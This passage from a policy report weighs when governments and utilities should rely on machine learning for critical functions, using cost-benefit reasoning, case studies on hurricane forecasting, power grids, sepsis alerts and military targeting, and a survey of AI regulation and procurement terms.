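The company can instead ask how likely failure would have to be to change its decision. If the model fails alone, machine learning remains the better choice until the chance of failure reaches about 2.1% a year, or once in 48 years. If it fails along with others, the threshold is about 0.66%, or once in 150 years. With the fallback, it is 1.4%, or once in 71 years. Engineers who have put fixed limits on pump pressure might be able to argue convincingly that serious failures will happen less than once in 48 years, but they would find it much harder to argue for less than once in 150 years.

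Operating experience could not show that the company meets the stricter limit. To be 95% confident that the annual chance of a serious failure is below 0.66%, the company would need about 450 years of operation without one. A hundred companies could accumulate that record in four and a half years, but only if their failures were independent, and the company needs the stricter limit because they are not.

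Refusing the model also relies on a guess. The 0.2% figure for conventional software may come from decades of records, but those records may be a poor guide to the next drought. Coglianese similarly argues that human judgement, like models, can fail in unprecedented events. He thinks a machine-learning system with the right data and feedback might even cope better than the alternatives, though nobody could be sure beforehand.

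There are still two reasons to be more cautious about the model. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems designed for uncertainty that can be represented statistically struggle with cascading failures and crises outside their training. Records of ordinary days are therefore least informative about the events that do the most damage. The probability of an attack is also not fixed, since attackers may become more interested in the model as it runs more pumping stations.

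The company can act on a range of probabilities if every value in the range leads to the same choice. Suppose its experts put the chance of failure between 0.3% and 1.2% a year. Without a fallback, and with shared failures, the limit is 0.66%, which falls inside that range, so the estimate does not settle the choice. With the fallback, the limit rises to 1.4%, and machine learning is the better choice across the whole range. The fallback lets the company decide without a more precise estimate because it reduces the damage from a failure. The company can check that reduction by switching the model off and timing how long its staff take to restore the supply.

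Some operators won't be able to contain the damage this way. If the experts' range still includes the limit, the safer course is a lower level of use, such as having the model advise an engineer who also has independent readings. The benefit will be smaller, but the operator can raise the level later. For the same reason, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend extending an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and withdrawing them if the agent fails.

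### Fixed limits or cost-benefit analysis

An advantage of cost-benefit analysis is that it can show the benefits lost by rejecting a model. If the model would have spotted 50 more strokes a year, the analysis should include those patients. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced draft guidance that would have organisations express technology risks in terms of money, mission and reputation, so that executives can compare them with other risks. A water company could then decide whether to spend its next million dollars on a fallback for the model or on replacing old pipes.

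The method is also easy to abuse. With shared failures and no fallback, the water company's model loses the comparison. If a manager who favors the model halves the estimated chance of failure to 0.5%, its value rises from $15 million to $27.5 million and it wins, and no existing record could prove the manager wrong. An average also treats a 1% annual chance of losing $2.5 billion as equivalent to losing $25 million every year. A government may reasonably consider the larger loss worse if it includes deaths or would exhaust its emergency services.

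A fixed limit needs no estimate of probability, and an inspector can check it quickly. An operator could still evade it by describing a task as low-risk, just as easily as US federal agencies dropped the high-risk label from some of their uses. A limit is harder to evade if it depends on something an inspector can observe, such as whether an agent has a password for the pump controls.

Fixed limits also block good uses. Suppose operators propose 100 uses of machine learning. Ninety are sound and would each bring a net benefit of $10 million. The other ten are dangerous and would do an average of $200 million of harm each. A ban on all 100 avoids the harm but gives up the benefits, so the net gain is zero. If reviewers approve all the sound uses and catch eight of the dangerous ones, the net gain is $500 million ($900 million in benefits minus $400 million in harm). If they catch only five,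 there is a net loss of $100 million. The ban is better when reviewers would catch fewer than 55% of the dangerous uses.

The choice between the methods therefore depends on how well reviewers can recognise a dangerous use. They have a reasonable chance with a small model that predicts pump failures from the company's own sensors, because they can test it on years of records and few outsiders can tamper with its inputs. They are much less likely to recognise danger in an agent that reads messages from the public. Nasr and colleagues found that defences can pass standard tests and still fail against attacks adapted to them, so a reviewer relying on those tests could easily approve a dangerous system.

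A government can combine fixed limits with cost-benefit analysis. Fixed limits make sense where the damage could be severe and reviewers cannot reliably judge the danger, as with the rule against language models making safety decisions. Within those limits, the government can use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to use a model and how much. The rule that agents should do only low-risk tasks is cruder, because it treats an agent that reads the public's email the same as one that reads only engineers' reports and can only reschedule inspections. It is a reasonable default for an operator who lacks the skill to tell those cases apart.

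Limits of this kind should not be permanent. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the conclusion of the May guidance, in which the agencies tell organisations to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. The agencies do not say there how to tell when these have matured. Since newer models resist attacks better, a limit set in 2026 could soon be too strict for some uses. A regulator could state in advance the conditions for relaxing it, for example that independent testers who know the defences have failed in a set number of attacks and that a drill without the agent has succeeded.

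### Systems already in use

Comiter would also apply the suitability test to existing systems. If a system proved too vulnerable for its current level of use, the operator would have to update it promptly, and in some cases take it offline until the update was ready.

The costs change once a model is in place. Before deployment, the water company could keep its conventional software at no extra cost. Five years later, it may have scrapped that software and lost the engineers who understood it. If the model's failures would coincide with its neighbours' failures, returning to conventional software would still be worth $8.4 million a year more than keeping the model without a fallback. But if rebuilding the old system costs $50 million, recovering the money would take about six years. The company would also need a way to run the pumps during the rebuild, so switching the model off at once might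 do more harm than leaving it on under closer supervision.

For this reason, Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place now, before AI becomes so embedded in infrastructure that changing course is too expensive. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The best time for the water company to repeat the test is just before it scraps the old controls, when it has some experience of the model and can still go back.

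## Four public functions compared

Hurricane forecasting, electricity supply, hospital care and military targeting already use machine learning, and mistakes in any of them can kill people. Information about them is less complete than in the water company example, which was invented and so could include every number needed. The table compares them on five points, including suppliers and correlated failure, which the suitability test's questions don't cover. Electricity has two rows because predicting equipment failures is a very different job from controlling the grid.

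| Use | Who shapes the inputs | Supplier dependence | Correlation with other systems | Fallback | Performance against the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane forecasts | Nature, measured mostly by public agencies | Moderate, and falling | Shared training data and starting conditions | Physics-based models and forecasters, in daily use | Better on path, about level on strength |
| Transformer maintenance | The utility's own meters | Vendor's software and updates | Low unless many utilities use one product | Replacement by age, or after failure | Promising, without a controlled comparison |
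| Automatic grid control | The utility's sensors, which an intruder could falsify | The same, with less time to react | High, because one network joins everyone | Relays and conventional controls | Little operating evidence |
| Sepsis warnings | Hospital staff, through measurements and orders | High, because the model is part of the records system | High, because hundreds of hospitals shared it | Nurses, doctors and simple scores | Poor in the original version |
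| Military targeting | Adversaries, and the military's own old files | High | System and reviewers may rely on the same files | Analysts, if enough remain | No current public figures |

### Hurricane forecasting

Officials decide whether to evacuate a coast partly based on the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts of a storm's track (its path) and intensity (the strength of its winds). Conventional models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will move, which requires a supercomputer. Google DeepMind's model, introduced in June 2025, learned from past weather instead. According to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), the model's training data included global weather history and 45 years of cyclone records, and models of this kind produce forecasts much faster than conventional ones.

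In a preliminary comparison covering 13 named storms in 2025, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami found that the five-day forecasts from DeepMind's model missed a storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles. The US government's main physics-based global model missed by 360, TechSpot reported. DeepMind's error was 54% smaller, but the realistic alternative is the National Hurricane Center's official forecast, for which forecasters compare many models and apply their own judgement. In its review of the 2025 season, the Center found that its official track forecasts had beaten most models, and that DeepMind's had done slightly better than the official ones at short range. NOAA, the Center's parent agency, judged DeepMind's model comparable to or slightly better than the official track forecast for Hurricane Melissa. The model's gain over the official forecasts was therefore small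 in the first year.

DeepMind's lead was larger in the second season. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported that by early September DeepMind's track forecasts were beating the official ones by up to 30% at five days, while the two were about level on intensity. In October, conventional models initially forecast that Hurricane Isaias would move towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model forecast a track to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

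Two seasons are a short record. One storm produces dozens of overlapping forecasts, so 13 storms provide much less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The official forecast is also an imperfect benchmark, because forecasters now see DeepMind's output before they write it. In 2026, their track forecasts would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. But they also try to keep forecasts from swinging back and forth between advisories, because a town that has heard two contradictory warnings may ignore the next one.

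A model that forecasts hurricane tracks well may still forecast intensity poorly. In 2025, an AI model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts beat the centre's own respected physics-based model on hurricane tracks but showed essentially no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A government that adopted the AI model because of its track forecasts could have sent people home before a storm that was about to strengthen.

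AI weather models share training data and starting conditions. Most of the leading ones were trained on ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather, made by fitting a physics-based model to old observations. Each forecast also starts from an estimate of current weather, usually from the European Centre or NOAA, which also combine observations with a physics-based model to produce it. An error in that estimate would affect both AI and conventional forecasts. In December 2025 NOAA introduced its own global AI model, built by retraining GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model.

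The models still differ despite this common ancestry. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis of Isaias by the weather company HurriLab that showed differences among the AI models. DeepMind's model did not share the European model's failure on intensity. But these comparisons rank models by average error, and a forecaster who sees two AI models agree also needs to know how often they have erred in the same direction.

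That knowledge would help governments decide how much to spend on keeping physics-based models. Suppose one AI model typically misses by 100 miles. Averaging it with an equally accurate model whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first model's cuts the typical miss only to 95 miles. Combining it instead with a physics-based model that typically misses by 150 miles, and giving that model 30% of the weight, would cut the typical miss to about 83 miles if the two models' errors were independent. The real gain would be smaller because both kinds of model start from the same observations, but the example shows why a less accurate model can be the more useful one to add.

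Agencies are becoming less dependent on suppliers. In August, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced the open release of the company's cyclone model and claimed that the model can give an extra day of warning. Agencies can therefore keep their own copies, though they would still rely on someone to develop the next version.

The evidence supports using the model as advice and giving it a lot of weight. This is roughly what the Center does. Its science and operations officer, Wallace Hogsett, told the National Weather Service that staff and partners tested the AI tools before using them in operational decisions, and forecasters began using them as guidance during the 2025 season. If several more seasons showed that AI models are rarely wrong at the same time when physics-based models are right, the Center could reasonably publish some track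 forecasts automatically, starting with storms far from land. The same evidence would not justify retiring the physics-based systems, because they supply the AI models' starting conditions.

### Electricity

A distribution transformer lowers the voltage for a street or a group of buildings. When it fails, they have no power until a crew replaces it. Entergy Louisiana uses smart meter data to predict which transformers are close to failing, so that crews can replace them in time. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, cites a report that the system has prevented 536 outages and over 48,000 minutes of interruption, or about 90 minutes per outage.

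A prevented outage is hard to count because once a crew has removed a transformer, nobody can observe whether it would have failed. If a company replaces 600 flagged transformers and only 300 were about to fail, counting every replacement as a success doubles the apparent benefit. Where a failure would be harmless, the company could leave a small random sample of flagged transformers in place and see how many fail. It should compare the result with that of a simple rule, such as replacing the oldest and most heavily loaded transformers first.

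The inputs come from the utility's own equipment, and a mistake usually means one unnecessary transformer or one local outage. A lack of data can be the bigger constraint. Stewart and colleagues point out that a utility with only a dozen recorded failures may have too few examples to train a model on its own. It will probably buy a product instead, and smaller utilities often lack the bargaining power to get a vendor to change it.

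Stewart and colleagues also say the Entergy system reroutes power automatically, and they present it as a success for closed-loop operation, in which software acts without waiting for a person. The 536 outages therefore mix two kinds of benefit. They can't show that it is safe to let a learned model control a grid, especially since utilities have long used conventional software to isolate a fault and route power around it.

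Grid control leaves much less room for error. North American grids run at 60 cycles a second, and a drop of 0.2 cycles is a major event that a model could mistake for noise. A bad command in one place also changes the voltage elsewhere. Real emergencies are rare, so researchers often train control models on simulated grids. Stewart and colleagues warn that simulation errors can add up to around 10% and that simulations often omit unusual events. An intruder who falsified the sensor readings could also make the model misoperate the grid. Stewart and colleagues describe one design in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check approves or rejects it. The check needs its own sensors, as the flood-warning rule needs its own gauge.

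Texas RE, the regional body that oversees grid reliability in most of Texas, rates AI as a moderate risk. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a March presentation for the industry, calls AI "a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators" and advises that people review its recommendations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, similarly describes systems that give its control-room staff recommendations in real time.

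Dziho's teaching examples show that average performance can hide serious weaknesses. One model had to find the points on a small test network where the voltage was at risk. It classified 38 of 45 points correctly, an accuracy of 84%, but missed 5 of the 21 that were at risk. Another model predicted hourly electricity demand in Texas without any weather data. Its average error was 480 megawatts, on a system whose peaks reach 70,000 to 85,000. Recent demand is a good guide on most days, which keeps the average error low, but nothing in the model's data would signal a coming freeze, when a wrong forecast could do the most harm.

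North American reliability rules require utilities to record the approved configuration of important systems and to control changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can change how a tool behaves by updating its model, without altering anything in that record. The same update could reach many utilities at once. Itron, which makes smart meters, is adding Nvidia AI processors to a platform that already supports more than 13 million devices, according to Stewart and colleagues. If a million devices each switched off a one-kilowatt load at the same moment, the grid would lose 1,000 megawatts of demand, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

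For maintenance, the evidence supports letting the model propose replacements that an engineer reviews. A random sample showing that most flagged transformers do fail would justify automatic work orders for the cheaper ones. For grid control, the evidence supports letting the model give advice, and letting it act automatically only where conventional equipment enforces the limits. That judgement could change if a utility ran a control model alongside its existing controls, without letting it act, and published how the two compared through several real emergencies.

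### Hospital sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs start to fail. Early antibiotics can save the patient, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. Epic, whose software holds patient records for much of American health care, supplied a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes using their vital signs, test results, medical history and medication orders. Hundreds of US hospitals used it.

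*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The study measured how often the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76–83%, but the study found 63%.

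| In every 1,000 hospital stays | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 66 |
| Patients the model flagged | 181 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 22 |
| Patients with sepsis the model missed | 44 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were not timely | 5 |

Clinicians would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and 38 to find a sepsis patient they had not already treated in time. At the threshold the hospital used, the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, but a program that never gave a warning would have been right for 93% of stays, because most patients do not get sepsis.

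Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. That is fair regarding the threshold, but changing the threshold only trades missed cases for false alarms and does not change the 63% figure. The study also covered only one hospital system, so the figures could be better or worse elsewhere.

A more basic difficulty is that doctors shape the model's inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis, she orders tests and antibiotics, and those orders enter the record the model uses. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the original Epic model did about as well as chance on scores from before clinicians had recognised the illness. Much of its apparent accuracy came from patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

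Because many hospitals used the same model, a change in the patients could affect them all at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that as Covid-19 arrived, the number of patients at these hospitals fell by 35% but the model's warnings rose by 43%. The share of patients who set off a warning each day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of those patients were dangerously ill, so the extra warnings were not all false. But nurses at the 24 hospitals had more alarms to answer in the same few weeks, when none of the hospitals had staff to lend.

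These figures are for an older version of Epic's model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) reported that Epic had changed the model's definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on doctors' antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should also make errors less similar across hospitals, though the hospitals would still share Epic's design and software.

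There is now better evidence for other warning systems too. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) evaluated TREWS at five hospitals. Death rates, adjusted for differences between the groups, were 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinicians confirmed the warning within three hours. Clinicians who respond quickly may also give better care in other ways, so the warning may account for only part of the difference.

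Sepsis warnings that don't use machine learning have also improved. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial of about 60,000 patients in Saudi Arabia. The warning used a fixed rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and it cut deaths by about 15% in relative terms. A hospital can read and check that rule, and nurses can apply it with pen and paper when the computers are down. A new model therefore has to do better than a cheap warning with stronger evidence behind it, not just better than no warning.

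The Michigan results did not justify clinical use of the original Epic model there without further work. For a current model, they justify a silent trial, in which the hospital records the scores without showing them to staff. If the model identifies patients with sepsis before their doctors do, the hospital could then use it as advice. Heavier reliance would be justified if a randomised comparison found that more patients survived with the model than with the fixed rule. Staff should in any case keep looking for sepsis themselves, because the studies of over-reliance found that people often defer to a failing system.

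### Military targeting and the Minab strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. Palantir supplies the current system, which combines several kinds of intelligence and helps staff choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

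On the first day of that war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from about 150 to 175 dead, including at least 123 children. In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) noted that the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility.

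AI's role in the strike is less certain than the deaths. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, reported that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. Some retellings went further. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), for example, mentions only AI in its headline, leaving out the other three causes.

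Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was not reporting an inquiry's findings, and the Pentagon had published none by 26 November.

These accounts may be compatible. If an old file listed the school as a military site, Maven could have worked as designed when it recommended the site, and an officer could have approved the strike after checking the same file. This error would not require anyone to deceive the system, although adversaries have reason to try. If 1% of the entries in a database are out of date and staff draw 1,000 targets from it at random, about ten will be wrong, and a reviewer who checks them against the same database will approve all of them.

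Checking targets properly takes a lot of staff time. If verifying one target from fresh evidence took an analyst four hours, verifying a thousand would take 500 eight-hour shifts. Planners can do much of this work before a war starts, but they would have to check again shortly before the strike because buildings change use. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that an Army unit using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of some 2,000. A unit of 20 could not do the old cell's work by hand if Maven failed, or independently check everything Maven produced.

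Public evidence on Maven's accuracy is thin and dated. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Army analysts correctly identified objects such as tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Image recognition has improved since then, but recognising a tank is a different task from knowing whether a building is now a school. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the software was introduced, but the US also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the software may not have caused the increase.

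A government that depends on suppliers can lose them, and it has a harder time tracing errors. Google, an early contractor on Project Maven, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the Minab strike, one day after President Trump had ordered the Defense Department to phase Claude out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, could not say what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Keeping the developer out of a classified system means the people who know the model best can't investigate its mistakes.

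US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Those checks will catch an outdated file only if they compare it with new images.

The evidence supports using Maven as advice, to sort images and direct analysts to places to check, but not treating its recommendation as grounds for a strike, even with an officer's signature, unless an analyst has confirmed the target from recent evidence that Maven did not supply. The Pentagon's full findings could change this conclusion. If they showed that staff without Maven would have chosen the school from the same file and approved it as a target just as quickly, the fault would lie mainly with the military's records and procedures, and there would be less reason to restrict Maven. If Maven had introduced the error, or had hidden a warning that analysts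 would otherwise have seen, even its use for sorting intelligence should be reconsidered.

### How much time there is to correct a mistake

An accuracy figure counts mistakes that people can still correct the same as mistakes they can't. The Hurricane Center issues a new forecast every six hours, so it can revise a five-day forecast about 20 times before the storm arrives. On the power grid, an engineer may have weeks to question whether a transformer needs replacing, but a faulty command can take effect in less than a second. A doctor may have a few hours to notice sepsis that a model has missed, while nobody can undo a missile strike.

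If a model is wrong 5% of the time, but four later checks each catch half of the remaining errors, about 0.3% of its decisions end in an uncorrected mistake. A model that is wrong 1% of the time, with no later checks, leaves about three times as many uncorrected mistakes. A government can therefore sometimes gain more by slowing a decision down to allow for checks than by buying a better model. This calculation holds only if each check brings new evidence, such as a fresh satellite pass or a second blood test.

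## Rules and purchasing terms for individual deployments

A government that wants a model to give only advice can order its own staff to use it that way, but it needs a contract term to bind a supplier and a law to bind a private water company. Most published procedures for deciding whether to deploy a model are voluntary. Binding rules differ in what triggers them, what they require, who checks compliance, and what happens to an operator that doesn't comply.

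### Limits set by statute

The strictest rules take the choice away from the operator. Congress included a limit on the use of AI with nuclear weapons in the US defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The policy covers how the weapons work, how crews verify orders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use the weapons requires "positive human actions".

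That last safeguard is the easiest to check, because an inspector can see whether a launch procedure includes a step that only a person can perform. But section 1638 names no inspector and sets no penalty. The safeguard also covers only the final step. The same section supports the use of AI in early warning networks, and a president who ordered a launch because of a model's false warning would still meet the requirement for human action. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment often accepted a failing system's answers, so a more complete rule would also require a source independent of the model to confirm its warnings.

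The *AI Guardrails Act*, a March 2026 bill from Senator Slotkin's office, would set firmer limits by prohibiting the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons or to conduct domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic lost its defence work after trying to keep a similar surveillance limit in its contract, whereas a statute would bind the department whichever supplier it used.

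For most critical functions, lawmakers want to allow some uses of machine learning and restrict others, so they sort uses by risk and set requirements for the riskier ones.

### Three ways of classifying uses

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, cover both private operators and public bodies. US federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21.

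| Rule | What triggers it | Who checks first | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | The system's provider | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| M-25-21 | AI output that is a principal basis for an agency decision with significant effects | The agency itself | The agency must stop using the AI |
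| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A significant effect on life, safety or rights in listed fields, including energy and drinking water | The operator, which can ask the science ministry to decide | An order to correct or stop, then a fine of up to 30 million won for ignoring it |

Under all three, the organisation that first judges whether the rule applies would save money by deciding that it does not. South Korea's option of asking the ministry partly solves this problem, because the ministry gains nothing from a lenient answer.

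### Safety components under the EU AI Act

In the Act's 2024 text, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give a system that monitors water pressure as an example. They exclude components used only for cybersecurity and describe safety components as protecting infrastructure but not necessary for it to function.

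Some systems are hard to classify. A model that sets a waterworks' pump speeds fits the definition because its failure could endanger people, but it may not fit the recitals' description because it is necessary for the water supply. A model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand is probably not a safety component, although a bad forecast during a freeze could contribute to a blackout.

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data, keep technical records, and design the system so that it logs events and people can oversee it. For infrastructure systems, the provider assesses its own compliance before sale, and national authorities can investigate later. The operator has to follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee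 the system, and suspend it if it appears dangerous. After a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the authorities must receive a report within two days. Each member state decides how far it will fine public bodies.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028.

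The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards, and authorities will presume that a provider that follows them complies with the Act (Data Protection Report, 2026). Without standards, the maker of a water-pressure model would have to guess how much accuracy and testing the law requires.

But utilities will spend another 16 months choosing systems before the duties begin. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. The 2024 text did require existing systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030. But a private utility that installs a model in November 2027 could run it for years without the safeguards the law would require of a new product launched two months later. Utilities could avoid most of that problem by writing the Act's requirements into the contracts they sign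 now.

### High-impact uses in US agencies

In the United States, OMB defines a high-impact use of AI as one whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects, including effects on critical infrastructure or public safety. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so a use may still count if a caseworker also contributes to the decision. But OMB's companion memorandum on purchasing, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, uses the phrase "the primary basis". A decision can have only one primary basis, so a contracting officer who read only this memorandum might leave out uses that the first definition covers.

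M-25-21 also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services, traffic control, medical diagnosis and eligibility for benefits. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact has to give written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer, who can disagree. The agency must also publish a summary of each such decision. Officials should have to justify these exceptions, but the requirement only helps when somebody has recognised that a use belongs on the list.

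Before deploying a high-impact use, the agency must test it under realistic conditions. If the agency cannot inspect the model or its data, it can send test questions to the service and study the answers. It must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with the existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where feasible. People affected by a decision should be able to get a human review and appeal when appropriate.

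These practices deal mainly with accidental error. They don't require an agency to show that it could still do its work if the supplier withdrew the model, or to find out how many other agencies would lose the model at the same time.

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI functionality. There are two main exceptions. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though OMB sets no numerical limits. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after a written risk assessment, if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

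The second ground for a waiver could favor agencies that have become dependent on a model. Suppose the benefits agency has relied on its letter-reading model for four years, has never tested it properly, and no longer has enough clerks to do without it. Taking it out of service for testing would delay thousands of payments, so the chief AI officer could truthfully call the requirement an unacceptable impediment. An agency that had kept its clerks would find it much harder to justify the same waiver. OMB could address this by granting such waivers only for a fixed period and requiring the agency to rebuild its fallback in that time.

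Waivers come with some controls. The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary. But nearly all the checking happens within the executive branch, and OMB states that the memo creates no rights for the public. A family that loses its benefits because of an untested model would have to rely on another law. The memo also excludes AI used as a component of national security systems, and it does not govern how private electricity companies use AI.

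### South Korea and Montana

South Korea's law applies directly to private operators in fields including energy, drinking water, health care, transport and nuclear facilities. An operator of high-impact AI has to plan how it will manage risks and protect users, have people supervise the system, and explain its results as far as is technically possible. The maximum fine is only about $20,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. The responsible ministry can also order that a system be stopped, which matters more to a utility because a day without the system could cost it far more than $20,000.

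In the United States, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires operators of AI systems that control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. However, operators only have to write the policy after they deploy the system. By then they may already have scrapped the old controls, and the policy should influence that decision most.

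### What purchasing contracts can add

A contract can set detailed terms for a particular product, and an agency can enforce it without waiting for a regulator. M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to options to extend older contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA) has since written a standard clause for language models, which took effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

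| Contract term | M-25-22 | GSA's clause for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the components | Details of subcontractors, as an optional selection criterion | Documented checks on subcontractors that handle government data |
| Notice of changes | Agencies should consider requiring notice of new AI features | Within seven days, if a change materially worsens bias, safeguards or performance |
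| Testing | Required, with data chosen by the agency | The government may run automated assessments |
| Stopping the AI | OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the previous one if it fails them | The government may suspend use at any time |
| Leaving the supplier | Terms on transferring knowledge, data and models | The contractor's liability for decommissioning costs has a limit |

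M-25-22 does not cover common commercial products with some AI inside, such as word processors. GSA's clause covers document and productivity tools built on language models, but not a small predictive model that forecasts pump failures. The clause also does not normally apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, even to prepare its work for the benefits agency, so the agency should ask about such use. OMB tells agencies to consider whether to require contractors to disclose it.

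### Component inventories

A component inventory lists the datasets, models, software libraries and hosts behind a product. M-25-22 does not require a full inventory, but having one lets an agency that hears about a flaw in a library search for that library instead of contacting every contractor. The inventory needs version numbers, because a flaw may affect only some releases, and the supplier has to update it with every release.

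The list is harder to complete further up the supply chain. GSA passes the clause's duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Will reports that Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this, writing that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The principle makes sense for privacy, because a company that never receives claimants' letters cannot leak them. It works less well for data poisoning, which happens while the developer is collecting training text, before any government data reaches the model.

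PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the draft clause's obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may publish a model for anyone to download and never sign a contract with the company that uses it. In the final version, contractors do not have to apply the foreign-control requirements to models whose code and training data are public as well as their weights, but models with only public weights are not exempt. The distinction makes sense for security because outsiders can inspect a fully open model's training data. But it could discourage contractors from offering open-weight models, which an agency can keep running after the developer withdraws.

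### Notice and testing of new versions

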